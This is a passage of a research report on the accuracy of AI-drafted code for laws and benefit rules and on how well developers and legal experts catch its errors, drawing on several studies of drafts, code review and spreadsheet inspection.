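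Without a test oracle (a source of known correct results), an agency coding a new rule couldn't tell which of its five drafts was the best. Comparing the drafts with one another would expose some errors, but not a misreading that all five share.

The figures from Singhal and Breaux have the same limitation. GPT-4o got 40% of paragraphs completely right on the first attempt, and for 62.1%, at least one of three attempts was completely right. Attempts beyond three helped only slightly. The researchers identified the right versions by comparing each attempt with a record that one of them had written by hand.

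### A draft can resemble the official model and be wrong

One of the submission models accompanies the rule on who has to notify the authorities, and checks whether somebody has supplied the required information about a wind turbine's noise. GPT-5.1's draft had eight decision steps, compared with 11 in the official model, and scored 0.85 out of 1 for structural similarity. The two look alike as diagrams, but they gave the same answer for only 30% of inputs. If both always return yes or no, reversing every answer in the draft would have raised the agreement to 70%.

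The similarity score depends on the paths through the diagram from the questions to the result, not on the rules inside each step, where this draft went wrong. A reviewer who checks that the boxes and arrows look sensible makes much the same comparison. Of the tested drafts with a similarity of at least 0.5, 36% agreed with the official model on fewer than half the inputs.

A correct draft can also look wrong. About half the steps in the official models only pass a value along unchanged. GPT-5.1 left out nearly all of these, so its drafts were much smaller than the originals. A reviewer who mistook these omissions for missing legal rules would waste time on them.

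Drafts resembled the official models less when the legal text was harder to read. For the duty models, similarity was 0.56 where sentences averaged 10 to 14 words and 0.22 where they averaged 17 to 24. Articles with nine or more cross-references scored 0.37, and those with four or fewer scored 0.60. Similarity is a poor guide to correctness, so these figures are only weak evidence about where the wrong answers are. But they fit Singhal and Breaux's finding that GPT-4o had particular trouble with references and conditions.

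### Three ways to prompt for one SNAP rule

The Georgetown team studied a single rule more closely. It checked by hand that the passage of Georgia's SNAP manual on who must register for work contained everything needed to write the program, then gave that passage to GPT-4o. So the mistakes in the resulting scripts can't come from missing documents.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Summary, then pseudocode, then Python |
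|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the inputs | Partly | Well | Well |
| Handles what the user enters | Poorly | Partly | Poorly |
| Covers the rules | Partly | Better | Partly |
| Gives the right result | No | Partly | No |
| Runs | Yes, but unstable | Yes | No |

The detailed prompt had eight instructions, including to list the inputs, reject invalid ones, cover unusual cases and include tests. It also told the model to keep the rules in a separate, easy-to-update file, but the model wrote the thresholds into the code. An instruction in the prompt doesn't show that the draft follows it, so a developer still has to check.

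The team expected the three-step method to do better, since each step is easier than the whole task. It did worse because the model saw only the previous step's output. When the summary left out an exemption, the model couldn't restore it in the pseudocode without the manual. The pseudocode also introduced new omissions. It didn't list "head of household" among the inputs, although the rule depends on it, so the Python script stopped when it tried to use that value.

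Small losses add up quickly in such a chain. If each step preserves 90% of the conditions in the text, three steps preserve

$$0.9^3 \approx 73\%.$$

Horner and colleagues also tried splitting the work into steps, with one model extracting the facts that the rules needed and another writing the rules, this time with the legal text available as well. GPT-4o reproduced 29 of the expert's 52 rules this way, compared with 32 when it did everything at once. The quality of the result depended mostly on the first step. That suggests an agency using a multi-step method should have a person check the first step's output before later steps build on its mistakes.

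The Georgetown comparison covers only one rule in one state, with one script for each method, and the team rated the scripts itself. The comparison shows how errors can spread from step to step, but not how often they do.

### What the source documents fix

A program needs a rule's amounts and time limits before it can apply the rule. The Georgetown team gave GPT-4o a form listing the SNAP values it needed for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, such as income limits by household size. In one version, the model filled in the form using only its training. In the other, it searched a collection of state policy documents, and the system added the passages it found to the prompt.

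| Type of rule | From memory | With policy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Income and asset limits | 0% correct in all three states | 100% |
| Citizenship and work requirements | 100%, except citizenship in Texas | 100% |
| Standard deductions | Mixed | 100%, except in Pennsylvania |
| Length of approval | Mixed | 100%, except in Georgia |

In the Georgetown work, the model also made mistakes on the monthly benefit amount in Texas when it was given documents. From memory, it did well on rules that are the same across the country and badly on those that vary by state. A model should therefore never fill in an amount without the official document.

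The form made the task much easier, though. When the team asked GPT-4o to find the rules in the documents without one, the results were unreliable and changed with the wording of the request. People had to write the form and decide which values to include, so a model that fills in every field correctly may still miss a rule that the form leaves out.

The details of one rule may be scattered among several sections of a state manual. A system that searches the manual and retrieves only a few short passages may miss one of the details, but if it retrieves long passages, the model may overlook the relevant sentence.

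### Errors that look right on the page

Errors are more worrying when the code runs and reads like the law, because they are harder to notice than a crash or a placeholder. Lorenzo and colleagues print several examples from their best model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen that they trained on Catala code.

In one example, the legal text sets the hourly minimum wage in Mayotte, a French overseas department, at €8.70. The draft has the right amount and place, but the text contains no dates and the model added incorrect ones. The draft applies the wage from January 1 to April 30, 2023, whereas the hand-written version applies it from May 1 to the end of that year. The program would therefore use the wage before it took effect and have no wage for the months when it was in force. A reviewer who compares the draft with the text will confirm the €8.70 and find nothing to contradict the dates.

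Another draft codes a table from the French housing benefit rules, with a different amount for each household size. It gets all nine amounts, the formula for families with more than six dependants, and the start date right. But its end date is September 30, 2023, while the hand-written version ends on December 31, 2022, so the draft would apply the old amounts for nine months too long.

The automatic scores didn't reveal this. Lorenzo and colleagues use CodeBLEU, which measures how closely code resembles a reference version, up to a maximum of 100. The draft with the wrong end date scored 95.0. A third draft, on the minimum wage elsewhere in France, scored only 91.9 because it applied a rule "up to April 30" where the reference had "before May 1". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the wrong draft scored higher than a correct one.

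These scores don't support the researchers' view that the drafts could go into production with moderate edits, and the researchers themselves say nobody should use the code as it stands. The 93% they report for valid syntax means only that a parser accepted the code. GPT-4.1 scored 2% without any examples of Catala and 89% with 16. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the language rather than from reading the law better.

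Omissions are just as hard to see. The Australian code lets a company close a complaint only if the customer agrees or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One draft from the experiments by Horner and colleagues had four rules, each allowing closure in one of those situations. All four are correct, so a reviewer checking the draft line by line would approve every line. But the draft omits the general rule that the company must otherwise keep the complaint open, and without that rule the four permissions have no effect.

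The models also mishandled references to other clauses. They wrote a plausible-looking condition, such as "clause 8.2.1(c) complied with", but their rules for clause 8.2.1(c) never made that condition true, so a company that had complied with the clause still couldn't close the complaint. They gave one 15-day time limit several names, including `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`, which a program treats as unrelated facts even though a lawyer would read them as the same thing. A developer could find both problems by tracing where each value comes from, without knowing any telecoms law.

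Across these experiments, the models got a rule's conclusion right more often than its conditions. In the comparison with the expert's rules, every label for "must", "may" or "must not" was correct. OpenAI's o3 produced the right conclusion for 44 of the expert's 52 rules, but matched both the conclusion and the conditions for only 36. GPT-4o produced the right conclusion for 42 and matched both for 32. One cause of the wrong conditions was joining alternatives with "and" where the law has "or", a mistake that also seems to affect the arrest-warrant rule on "staying" in a country.

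Average scores can hide errors in exemptions. Singhal and Breaux ran 22 checks on the record of each paragraph, covering such things as who has a duty, when it applies and which other rules it refers to. The drafts passed about 89% of the checks on content, counting only the best of several attempts at each paragraph. They passed 86% of the checks on exemptions, but most paragraphs contain no exemption, and a draft passes the check on those by recording none. Where the law did contain an exemption, the draft captured it correctly only 37.5% of the time.

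AI drafts also did badly at capturing links between rules. Maryland law lets a company delay telling people about a data breach if the police say a notice would impede an investigation. Another paragraph requires the notice as soon as reasonably practicable once the police say it no longer would. A draft could record both paragraphs accurately but miss the connection between them, and a company relying on it might delay the notice indefinitely.

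GPT-4o made the same kind of omission when it explained rules in ordinary language, though this is only indirect evidence, since a summary isn't code. The Georgetown team asked it questions about SNAP with state policy documents available, and two people scored the responses from one to five. Depending on the state, the average score was between 4.2 and 4.8 for accuracy and between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. When told to summarise Pennsylvania's policy without skipping important details, it scored five for accuracy and one for completeness. The scorers weren't experts in state policy, so they may have missed some errors, but the gap between accuracy and completeness is large.

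### When the reference is wrong

All these error rates assume that the hand-made version is correct, which it sometimes probably isn't. The Australian code requires a company to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timetable or asks for urgent treatment. The expert's rules covered only the first case. Some models covered both, and their extra rules counted as mistakes.

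In France, households lose their housing benefit if they sublet part of their home, unless the subtenant is under thirty. The AI draft garbled this into a single condition that isn't valid Catala. But the hand-written reference, at least as Lorenzo and colleagues print it, seems to make the exception for subtenants *over* thirty, so a draft with the correct age would have scored lower for it.

Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders worked separately on the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Even after they had agreed on a common set of terms, only 26% to 53% of their rules corresponded in meaning. A model that reproduces 69% of an expert's rules is above that range, but the comparison favors the models because their prompt included three examples of the expert's style and the texts were different. Since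 experts disagree this much, a mismatch with one expert's version is weaker evidence of error than a wrong amount or a missing exemption.

Singhal and Breaux compared the text of each recorded detail after removing punctuation and common words, so a draft could fail just for phrasing a condition differently. Their 40% is probably too low as an estimate of how often GPT-4o captured a paragraph's meaning. But no check applied the recorded law to an actual breach, so a paragraph that passed every check might still lead to a wrong decision.

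### How far these results date

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the newer GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning switched off. In all five experiments, models wrote drafts without testing and fixing them, whereas PolicyEngine's workflow and the Bun port use current frontier models as agents that do both. The error rates are best read as those of a first draft from an older model, and a current agent would probably make fewer mistakes.

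An agent would make fewer mistakes of some kinds but not others. An agent that runs its code would find the missing "head of household" input and the invalid Catala within seconds. These errors were already becoming rare, since 99% of the drafts in the breach-notification experiment ran. An agent with access to the official sources could also look up the dates for the Mayotte wage. But a dropped exemption doesn't make the code fail, so the agent would find it only by rereading the law or running a test that somebody had written for that exemption.

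Stronger reasoning may help with the rereading, but the evidence is limited. Horner and colleagues tested o3, which works through a problem before answering, alongside GPT-4o, which doesn't. o3 reproduced 36 of the expert's rules and GPT-4o reproduced 32. But o3 also wrote ten more rules in total, and a smaller share of its rules matched the expert's (63%, compared with 68%). Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

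Graus has published the data and code, so others can repeat the Dutch experiment with a newer model and let it run tests. But the official permit models are also public, so a newer model may have seen them in training, and a high score could partly reflect memorisation. The Georgetown team suggests comparing drafts with existing eligibility systems, many of which already have test cases. A state benefits agency could run this comparison with less risk of memorisation, because agencies don't publish the code for those systems.

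## Whether developers catch errors in generated code

A developer who carefully reads a short program finds about half of its errors. That rate comes from experiments on code with known errors, and it was much the same in 2024 as in the early 1980s. The evidence on AI-written code is weaker. Researchers at Microsoft and in Sweden have tested whether an AI label changes how developers review code, but neither group counted how many of a model's own mistakes the developers found.

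### What developers find without a model's help

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 74 people look for faults in four small programs. Of these people, 42 were students at the University of Maryland and 32 were professionals at NASA and one of its contractors. The programs were 145 to 365 lines long and together contained 34 known faults. The original programmers had made more than half of these faults. Each person checked three programs, using a different technique for each. They read the code of one program, worked out what it did and compared that with the specification. They ran tests on the other two, choosing inputs based on the specification for one and on the code for the other.

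On average, people found 50% of a program's faults, though individual results ranged from none to all of them. The professionals also averaged 50%, but their detection rate was about 16 percentage points higher when reading than when testing. Experience helped only a little. The eight most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years of work, found 5.0 faults per program, compared with 3.9 for the most junior group.

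The professionals also estimated that they had found 75% of the faults, when they had really found 50%. A reviewer who had found six faults and believed this was three-quarters of the total would expect two more, but at the true rate there would be six more. Estimates were most accurate after reading the code. After testing from the specification, they were unrelated to the real result.

Some kinds of fault were much easier to find than others.

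| Kind of fault | Example | Share found, all techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The program indexes words of three letters, when it should index only longer ones | 65% |
| Initialisation | The program sets the line length to 31 characters instead of 30 | 62% |
| Control | An instruction to replace a missing record adds a new one | 53% |
| Interface | A routine reports that a list with one item is empty | 34% |
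| Data | A word that appears twice in a title gets two index entries | 25% |
| Cosmetic | An error message contains a spelling mistake | 11% |

A boundary error like the first example would give a benefit to the wrong people if it occurred in a rule about age or income. Computation faults were the easiest to find, which is mildly encouraging, although the table has only one to three examples of some other kinds.

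Reviewers found missing code about as often as wrong code (52% and 51%). This is surprising, because missing code leaves nothing on the page to notice. They could probably do this because they had a correct specification to compare the code with. If the specification says that a graph should show points with negative values, a reviewer can look for the code that plots them. A developer can check for a dropped legal exception this way only if the specification mentions the exception.

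The inputs testers chose triggered 68% of the faults, but testers overlooked about 30% of the faults that then showed up in the output. An agency can avoid these oversights if somebody writes down the correct output beforehand and a computer compares it with the actual output.

A recent experiment produced almost the same average. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines and recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. In the reviews done without automated help, the median reviewer found 50% of the planted issues. This isn't quite the same measure as the older one, because only about 14 of the 48 issues would make a program do the wrong thing. The rest were problems such as duplicated code or misleading comments.

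Developers can miss security flaws even when they are looking for them. When 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a reviewer with a long list of findings may be thorough, quick to label code as vulnerable, or both.

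### Longer programs and faster reading

The NASA and contractor staff found about 75% of the faults in a 147-line program for handling lists, but only 28% of those in the 365-line database program. The database program also did a more complicated job and contained more faults, so its length may not fully explain the lower detection rate.

*Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, draws on software research to recommend that people inspect no more than about 200 lines per session and stop after about two hours. Reviewers who go faster find fewer errors. This is a problem for AI drafting because a model can write 200 lines much faster than a person can check them. The 7,000-line French housing-benefit program would take 35 such sessions.

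Dividing a large program into small pieces makes each session easier, but a reviewer who sees only one piece may miss a fault in how it works with another. PolicyEngine's agents missed a fault of this kind in how two British benefits work together. Somebody would still have to check the whole calculation after the last session.

### Spreadsheet formulas

A benefit calculation is more like a spreadsheet than a program that formats text, because it is a chain of formulas in which one wrong formula can carry through to the final amount. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) counts nine experiments in which a total of more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets for errors. They found 60% of the errors on average. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which participants found 56%. Qualified accountants did slightly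 better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

According to Panko, one person inspecting software catches 20% to 40% of the errors. He lists Basili and Selby's work among his sources, but their tables show 50%, or 54% for code reading. *Thinking is Bad* gives 50% to 60% for individuals, which fits those tables better.

Some errors are much harder to find than others, which an average detection rate doesn't show. Panko describes an experiment by Anderson in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, and fewer than 40% found each of the hardest seven. More than 40% missed even the easiest error, and nobody found all 14. An agency's reviewers could therefore find 60% of errors on average and still miss one type almost every time.

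Omissions may be among the hardest. In an experiment on how people build spreadsheets, participants had to work out the labour for a wall from a description of two-person crews working three eight-hour days. The right answer is

$$2 \times 3 \times 8 = 48 \text{ hours.}$$

Many participants left out one of the three numbers, and omissions made up 53% of all the errors. If they forgot that each crew has two people, they got 24 hours, which looks reasonable. A benefit formula that didn't multiply by the number of children would also return a reasonable-looking amount. Panko warns that reviewers rarely find omissions, especially those that come from misunderstanding the situation. Basili and Selby's reviewers were comparing the code with a specification that described what was missing, which may explain the higher figure of 52% in that study.

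### Why a second and third reviewer add less than expected

*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheets and a US law on financial reporting, gives the results of an experiment that Panko ran in 1999. Students working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. The spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, but checking it took them about 45 minutes. They were less successful at finding errors in longer formulas.

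The improvement from 63% to 83% is useful, but it's smaller than simple probability would suggest. If each reviewer had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, three of them would together find

$$1 - (1 - 0.63)^3 \approx 95\%.$$

The students fell short because they tended to miss the same errors. An invented example gives almost exactly the observed result. Suppose that half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer finds 96% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer finds 30%. One reviewer then finds 63% overall, and three find

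$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.04^3\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.70^3\right) \approx 83\%.$$

Nearly all of the improvement is in the hard errors, where the detection rate rises from 30% to 66%. *Thinking is Bad* describes the same pattern in the real experiment. Each further reviewer with the same training would add less, and might not help at all with an error that none of them knows enough to recognise.

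The students could have gotten almost the same benefit without discussing the spreadsheet. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of people who had worked alone into every possible group of three, and calculated that these groups would have corrected 81% of the errors on average, close to the 83% that real groups corrected. An agency could therefore have three people review a draft separately and then combine their lists of errors, which would also keep the first person to speak from influencing the others.

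### Does an AI label change the review?

An experiment at Microsoft found no sign that developers trust code too much or too little when they know a model wrote it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which 447 of the company's engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the website randomly described the author as having used AI or not, and as either a junior or a very senior engineer.

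The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. But they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was labelled as a junior colleague's work. If this carries over to government, a draft submitted under a respected specialist's name may get a more favourable review than it deserves, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

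There are two reasons to be cautious about the missing AI effect. Almost 98% of these engineers already used AI to write code, and an earlier experiment at a Chinese technology company found that reviewers who hadn't adopted AI did mark down colleagues who used it. Some engineers may also not have noticed the label, which appeared without highlighting in a short message next to the code.

The experiment provides little evidence about how many bugs people caught. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers measured only ratings and the number of comments. Some engineers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. The only piece that AI had written for the study had no planted bugs.

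Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker in a laboratory to record where 32 software practitioners looked while reviewing four short Python files. Some sections carried a label saying that an AI tool had written them, together with a date and the prompt. In fact, people had written all the code and the tool was fictional, so the researchers could show the same lines with and without the label.

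Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex sections. They didn't read it more thoroughly, judging by the length of the jumps their eyes made between points. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research that found people who look longer at faulty code tend to find more bugs, so longer looks might still help. But they didn't score how many of the planted faults participants found in their own study, so it's unclear whether the extra time led participants to find more.

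Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in the label, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. Using the prompt this way is sensible for ordinary software, but for legal code it depends on what the prompt contains. If an analyst asked for "a rule that exempts carers of young children" and the law also exempts carers of disabled adults, code that matches the prompt exactly will be wrong.

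In surveys, unlike in the experiments, developers say they treat AI-written code differently. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), developers ranked the steps they take when reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to a program). When AI had written most of the change, they ranked running the code and checking the tests higher, and understanding the change's purpose lower, from about third to about fourth on average. These priorities are reasonable for code that may not work, but running a program doesn't reveal a misread exemption unless somebody knows what the result should be. Leaving the purpose until later would therefore be a mistake when the code implements legislation.

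Respondents also worried more about responsibility when AI had written the change. Asked for the two things most likely to make them stop a review, 29% chose uncertainty about who owned an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a change written by a person. But these are self-reports, and the professionals who believed they had found 75% of the faults show how unreliable self-reports can be. *Plausible Is Not Enough* calls for controlled experiments that measure how many defects reviewers detect.

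Company records offer an indirect check, because if reviewers were too lenient with AI-written code, developers should have to fix it more often afterwards. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), developers submitted more fixes in the week after submitting an AI-labelled change, but they also submitted more new features. After allowing for this general increase in activity, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The study calls the result suggestive because its data don't show whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change. It also counts only faults noticed within two weeks, whereas an applicant who wrongly loses a benefit may take months to complain, or never do so.

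### Reviewers who start from a model's review

An agency can also have a model review the code first and list possible problems. A developer then decides which are real and looks for others. Tufano and colleagues tested this arrangement with GPT-4.

Developers in the experiment reviewed code with no help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had prepared this last review themselves but told the developers it was automated. Developers completed 24 reviews in each condition.

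| | No help | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added very little. They kept 89% of what the model had reported and mostly stayed on the lines it had flagged. They ended up reporting more issues than unaided developers did, but the additional ones tended to be minor. In one program, GPT-4 didn't report that a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

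This is a particular kind of automation bias. The developers spent no less time than people without help, so they didn't simply accept the model's findings. Their mistake was to let those findings guide where they looked, and they may have treated the lines the model hadn't mentioned as already checked.

The bias also weakens the benefit of having several reviewers. Three people working separately find more errors than one person because they notice different things, and the unaided developers commented on a wider range of lines. If all three start from the same automatic review, their findings will overlap more, and the second and third reviewers will add less.

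But the experiment was small, so its finding of "no difference" is imprecise. In the regression Tufano and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval ranges from GPT-4's review halving the odds of finding a planted issue to doubling them. If the chance of finding an issue were 50% without the review, it could be anywhere from about 33% to 66% with it. The differences in time and confidence could also be due to chance.

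Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the automatic one. If GPT-4 finds 42% of the errors, a developer working alone finds 50%, and their misses are unrelated, the two together find

$$1 - (1 - 0.42)(1 - 0.50) = 71\%.$$

Developers who started from the model's review reached only 50%. The real gain from having developers do a full review and then read the model's list would probably be smaller, because some errors are hard for both developers and the model to catch. Doing both steps would also take more time.

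GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably find more errors. If a model found 90% of them, a developer who checked only the code it flagged would also find about 90%, far more than a careful developer working alone. Reading the code independently first would raise the figure to 95%. The bias would still exist, but it would reduce the share of errors found by five percentage points instead of 21.

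The argument for having a model flag lines for developers to check is strongest for ordinary bugs. A model that misread the statute when drafting the code may repeat the mistake when reviewing it, and a developer who checks only the flagged lines would then miss the error too.

Newer work doesn't settle whether developers still follow the tool this closely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests AI review agents on finding bugs, still relies on the findings from 2024 when it warns against trusting automatic reviews too much. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. This low rate is compatible with the 89% in the experiment, because leaving a comment in a list takes no effort, whereas somebody has to put a suggested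 change into the program and deal with the results. Developers who reject most of a tool's suggestions can still neglect the parts of the code that it didn't mention.

In the same study, reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. They may have been more careful, or the code may have needed more correction. The number of rounds doesn't show how many errors remained.

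### From software faults to benefit rules

Many errors in AI-drafted legal code are ordinary software faults, such as the missing school-status input in the Georgia script. A sensible first guess is that developers catch about half of these faults.

The guess is much less safe for errors of legal meaning, because none of these experiments asked developers to compare a program with a statute. Tufano and colleagues deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand without special knowledge, such as a stopwatch and a game of noughts and crosses. Few developers know legal details such as which carers Georgia excuses from registering for work.

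Developers are also unlikely to find a missing legal exception if their specification omits it too, as in the wind-turbine example. Reading the code more slowly or having two colleagues review it as well wouldn't help.

This lowers the overall detection rate. Let $s$ be the share of a draft's errors that a developer could recognise from the specification and the code, and $d$ the share of those that the developer finds. Developer review then removes $s \times d$ of all the errors. If 40% of the errors are misreadings that the specification repeats, then $s = 0.6$, and with $d = 0.5$ a developer finds

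$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%.$$

The 40% is invented, and the real figure would vary from rule to rule. But an agency that tests its developers by planting software bugs will learn only $d$, and could easily mistake it for the overall rate.

The number of errors in a draft may also affect how carefully developers review it. The programs that Basili and Selby used had between six and 12 faults each, and participants knew that their task was to find them. An agency's developers might check many correct drafts before one with a missing exemption, and by then they may be reading less carefully. Detection rates could therefore be higher in experiments than in everyday work. But agency staff who work on the same programme for years would know its rules better than a visiting programmer, and might notice that something is missing.

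Researchers could use the drafts that Graus has published to measure directly whether developers catch errors in generated code. Each draft comes with the government's own version of the rule, so anyone can find the inputs for which the two versions give different results and decide which differences are real errors. Developers could review the drafts with the official list of inputs, the legal text, or both. Unlike the planted bugs, these errors would be ones that a model had made, and the results would show how much of the work a developer can do before a policy expert is needed.

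## Whether policy experts and lawyers catch misread law

A developer who works from a specification can't see that it misreads the law, so policy experts and lawyers have to catch these errors. It's unclear how many they catch. Researchers have planted bugs in programs and counted how many developers find, but nobody seems to have done the same with lawyers who review coded law. Less direct evidence shows how often legally trained people code the same provision the same way, and what happens when law students and programmers build a tool together.

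### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The Australian copyright experiment that Horner and colleagues describe took place in late 2020. Three legally trained research assistants, who already knew each other from a larger coding project, turned sections of the Copyright Act into if-then rules built from named terms. In the first week, they coded four exceptions to copyright infringement, including one for research or study, without communicating. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the main terms, then separately coded three sections on what copyright covers and when someone infringes it.

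A program counted the terms and rules that each pair of coders had in common, and divided that number by the average number the two had written. If one coder wrote 40 terms, another wrote 60, and they shared 20, the similarity would be

$$\frac{20}{(40+60)/2} = 40\%.$$

The researchers made this comparison on the files as the coders had written them, and again after tidying them, for example by putting all the names in the present tense and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

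| Average similarity | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

By the second week the coders mostly used the same vocabulary, but they still combined it into different rules more often than not. Their agreement on rules averaged 39% over the three pairs, consistent with the range of 26% to 53% that Horner and colleagues give.

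The meeting may not explain the whole increase from 17% to 39%. The coders worked on different sections in the second week, and a list of a copyright owner's rights may be easier to agree on than an exception for fair use. There were also only three coders. The program compared words, so it counted some rules as different even though they would give the same result in every case.

Many of the differences between coders were harmless. For example, one section gives copyright owners control over commercial rental, except for computer programs. One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" as a condition, while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception, and either version is fine.

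Other differences concern the meaning of the law. The Act lists five matters that "shall" be considered when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One coder recorded them as plain facts instead of obligations, so that version doesn't require anyone to consider them. One coder also treated "research or study" as a single term, while another separated the two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, and the researchers thought the combined term risked departing from the law. The combined term needn't change any result, because either purpose is enough for the exception, but it leaves no place to define each word separately.

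A reviewer who saw only one of these versions could easily have accepted it. The choices became obvious once somebody compared the versions.

### Law students and programmers on the same team

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded 15 teams as they turned part of US bankruptcy law into a website that tells people whether they can get rid of a debt. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had some professional legal experience. All participants were students or recent graduates, and each team had up to five hours. One of the researchers, Ben Green, doubts that people can oversee government algorithms.

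The excerpt covers three kinds of debt. Bankruptcy doesn't cancel debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, or child support and alimony. It cancels student debt only if repaying it would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents. Courts assess each kind separately, and nobody disputes this, so a correct tool has to give advice on every kind a person has.

Only two of the 15 tools got this point of law right. One was from the six teams with a law student, and the other was from a pair of computer scientists, one of the nine teams without. With so few teams, it's impossible to tell whether having a law student made errors less likely, but five of the six teams that had one still got the law wrong.

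Suppose a tool asks whether a person has debts from fraud, family support, or student loans, in that order, and stops at the first "yes". Of the eight possible combinations of answers, the tool gives complete advice for the four in which the person has at most one kind of debt, and incomplete advice for the other four. A tester who tries each kind of debt by itself will find nothing wrong, but a lawyer who tries a person with both a fraud debt and a student loan will immediately see that the advice leaves out the loan.

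The law students usually understood the law. They spent a median of 31 minutes researching it, compared with seven minutes for the computer scientists, and said nothing incorrect when they discussed it directly. Most of the mistakes arose when they passed their understanding on. Five of the six mixed teams used a written outline, a flowchart or something similar to do so. Some of these documents left out where the questions should stop, or what to do about a person with several kinds of debt. One flowchart ended as soon as somebody reported a fraud debt.

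The computer scientists then treated the document as final. Even when an expert finds an error, it can go uncorrected. In one team, the law student noticed during a demonstration that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team changed nothing.

The law students also left most of the testing to their partners, and in three of the six teams they took no part in it. In another case, a test exposed an error, but the error didn't appear when the programmer reran the tool with slightly different inputs, and the law student agreed to submit the tool unchanged.

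In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student kept returning to the statute and read passages from court decisions aloud, and the programmer asked questions about them. The law student also asked what each program file did, and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode with explicit branches. In the successful team of two programmers, one looked up the section online and talked the other out of a misreading. Programmers who had divided the legal research between them had no such arguments, because each accepted whatever the other reported. That is a reason to have two reviewers read the same provisions instead of half each.

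### Noticing a choice and settling it too strictly

The law students did have one clear advantage. All six mixed teams recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous, and none of the nine teams of computer scientists did.

In most of the United States, courts use a three-part test. Debtors must show that they couldn't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan, that their situation is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Federal courts in two regional circuits instead weigh all the circumstances, which is more lenient.

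| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored it and treated all student debt as permanent | 1 | 0 |
| Used a stricter version of the courts' tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

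The stricter versions came from the law students' belief that a computer needs a sharp limit. Many of them replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. Another team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but judges have said that debtors may keep a few comforts, such as a television or a pet.

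These students knew the courts' tests but departed from them because they were thinking about what the program could handle. A reviewer who thinks the same way will probably approve a poverty-line threshold in an AI draft. Concern about what software can handle can also affect policy itself. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) cites a Massachusetts legal-services employee who said technology staff had talked officials out of benefits policies that were hard to automate.

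The law students were at least wary of their tools. Four of the six would have put theirs on a legal-advice website, but none would have let it decide court cases. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let theirs decide them. The law students doubted that any such tool could handle difficult cases, but they didn't notice that their own gave incomplete advice in simple ones.

The experiment may understate what a benefits agency's experts can do. The participants were students who were new to the statute, and nobody required them to write tests. They were also building a tool under time pressure, not reviewing someone else's draft. Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to projects with large budgets, long schedules and standard engineering practices. But an agency specialist will have the same difficulty explaining a rule to a programmer and checking that the program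 follows the explanation.

### What to do when the experts disagree

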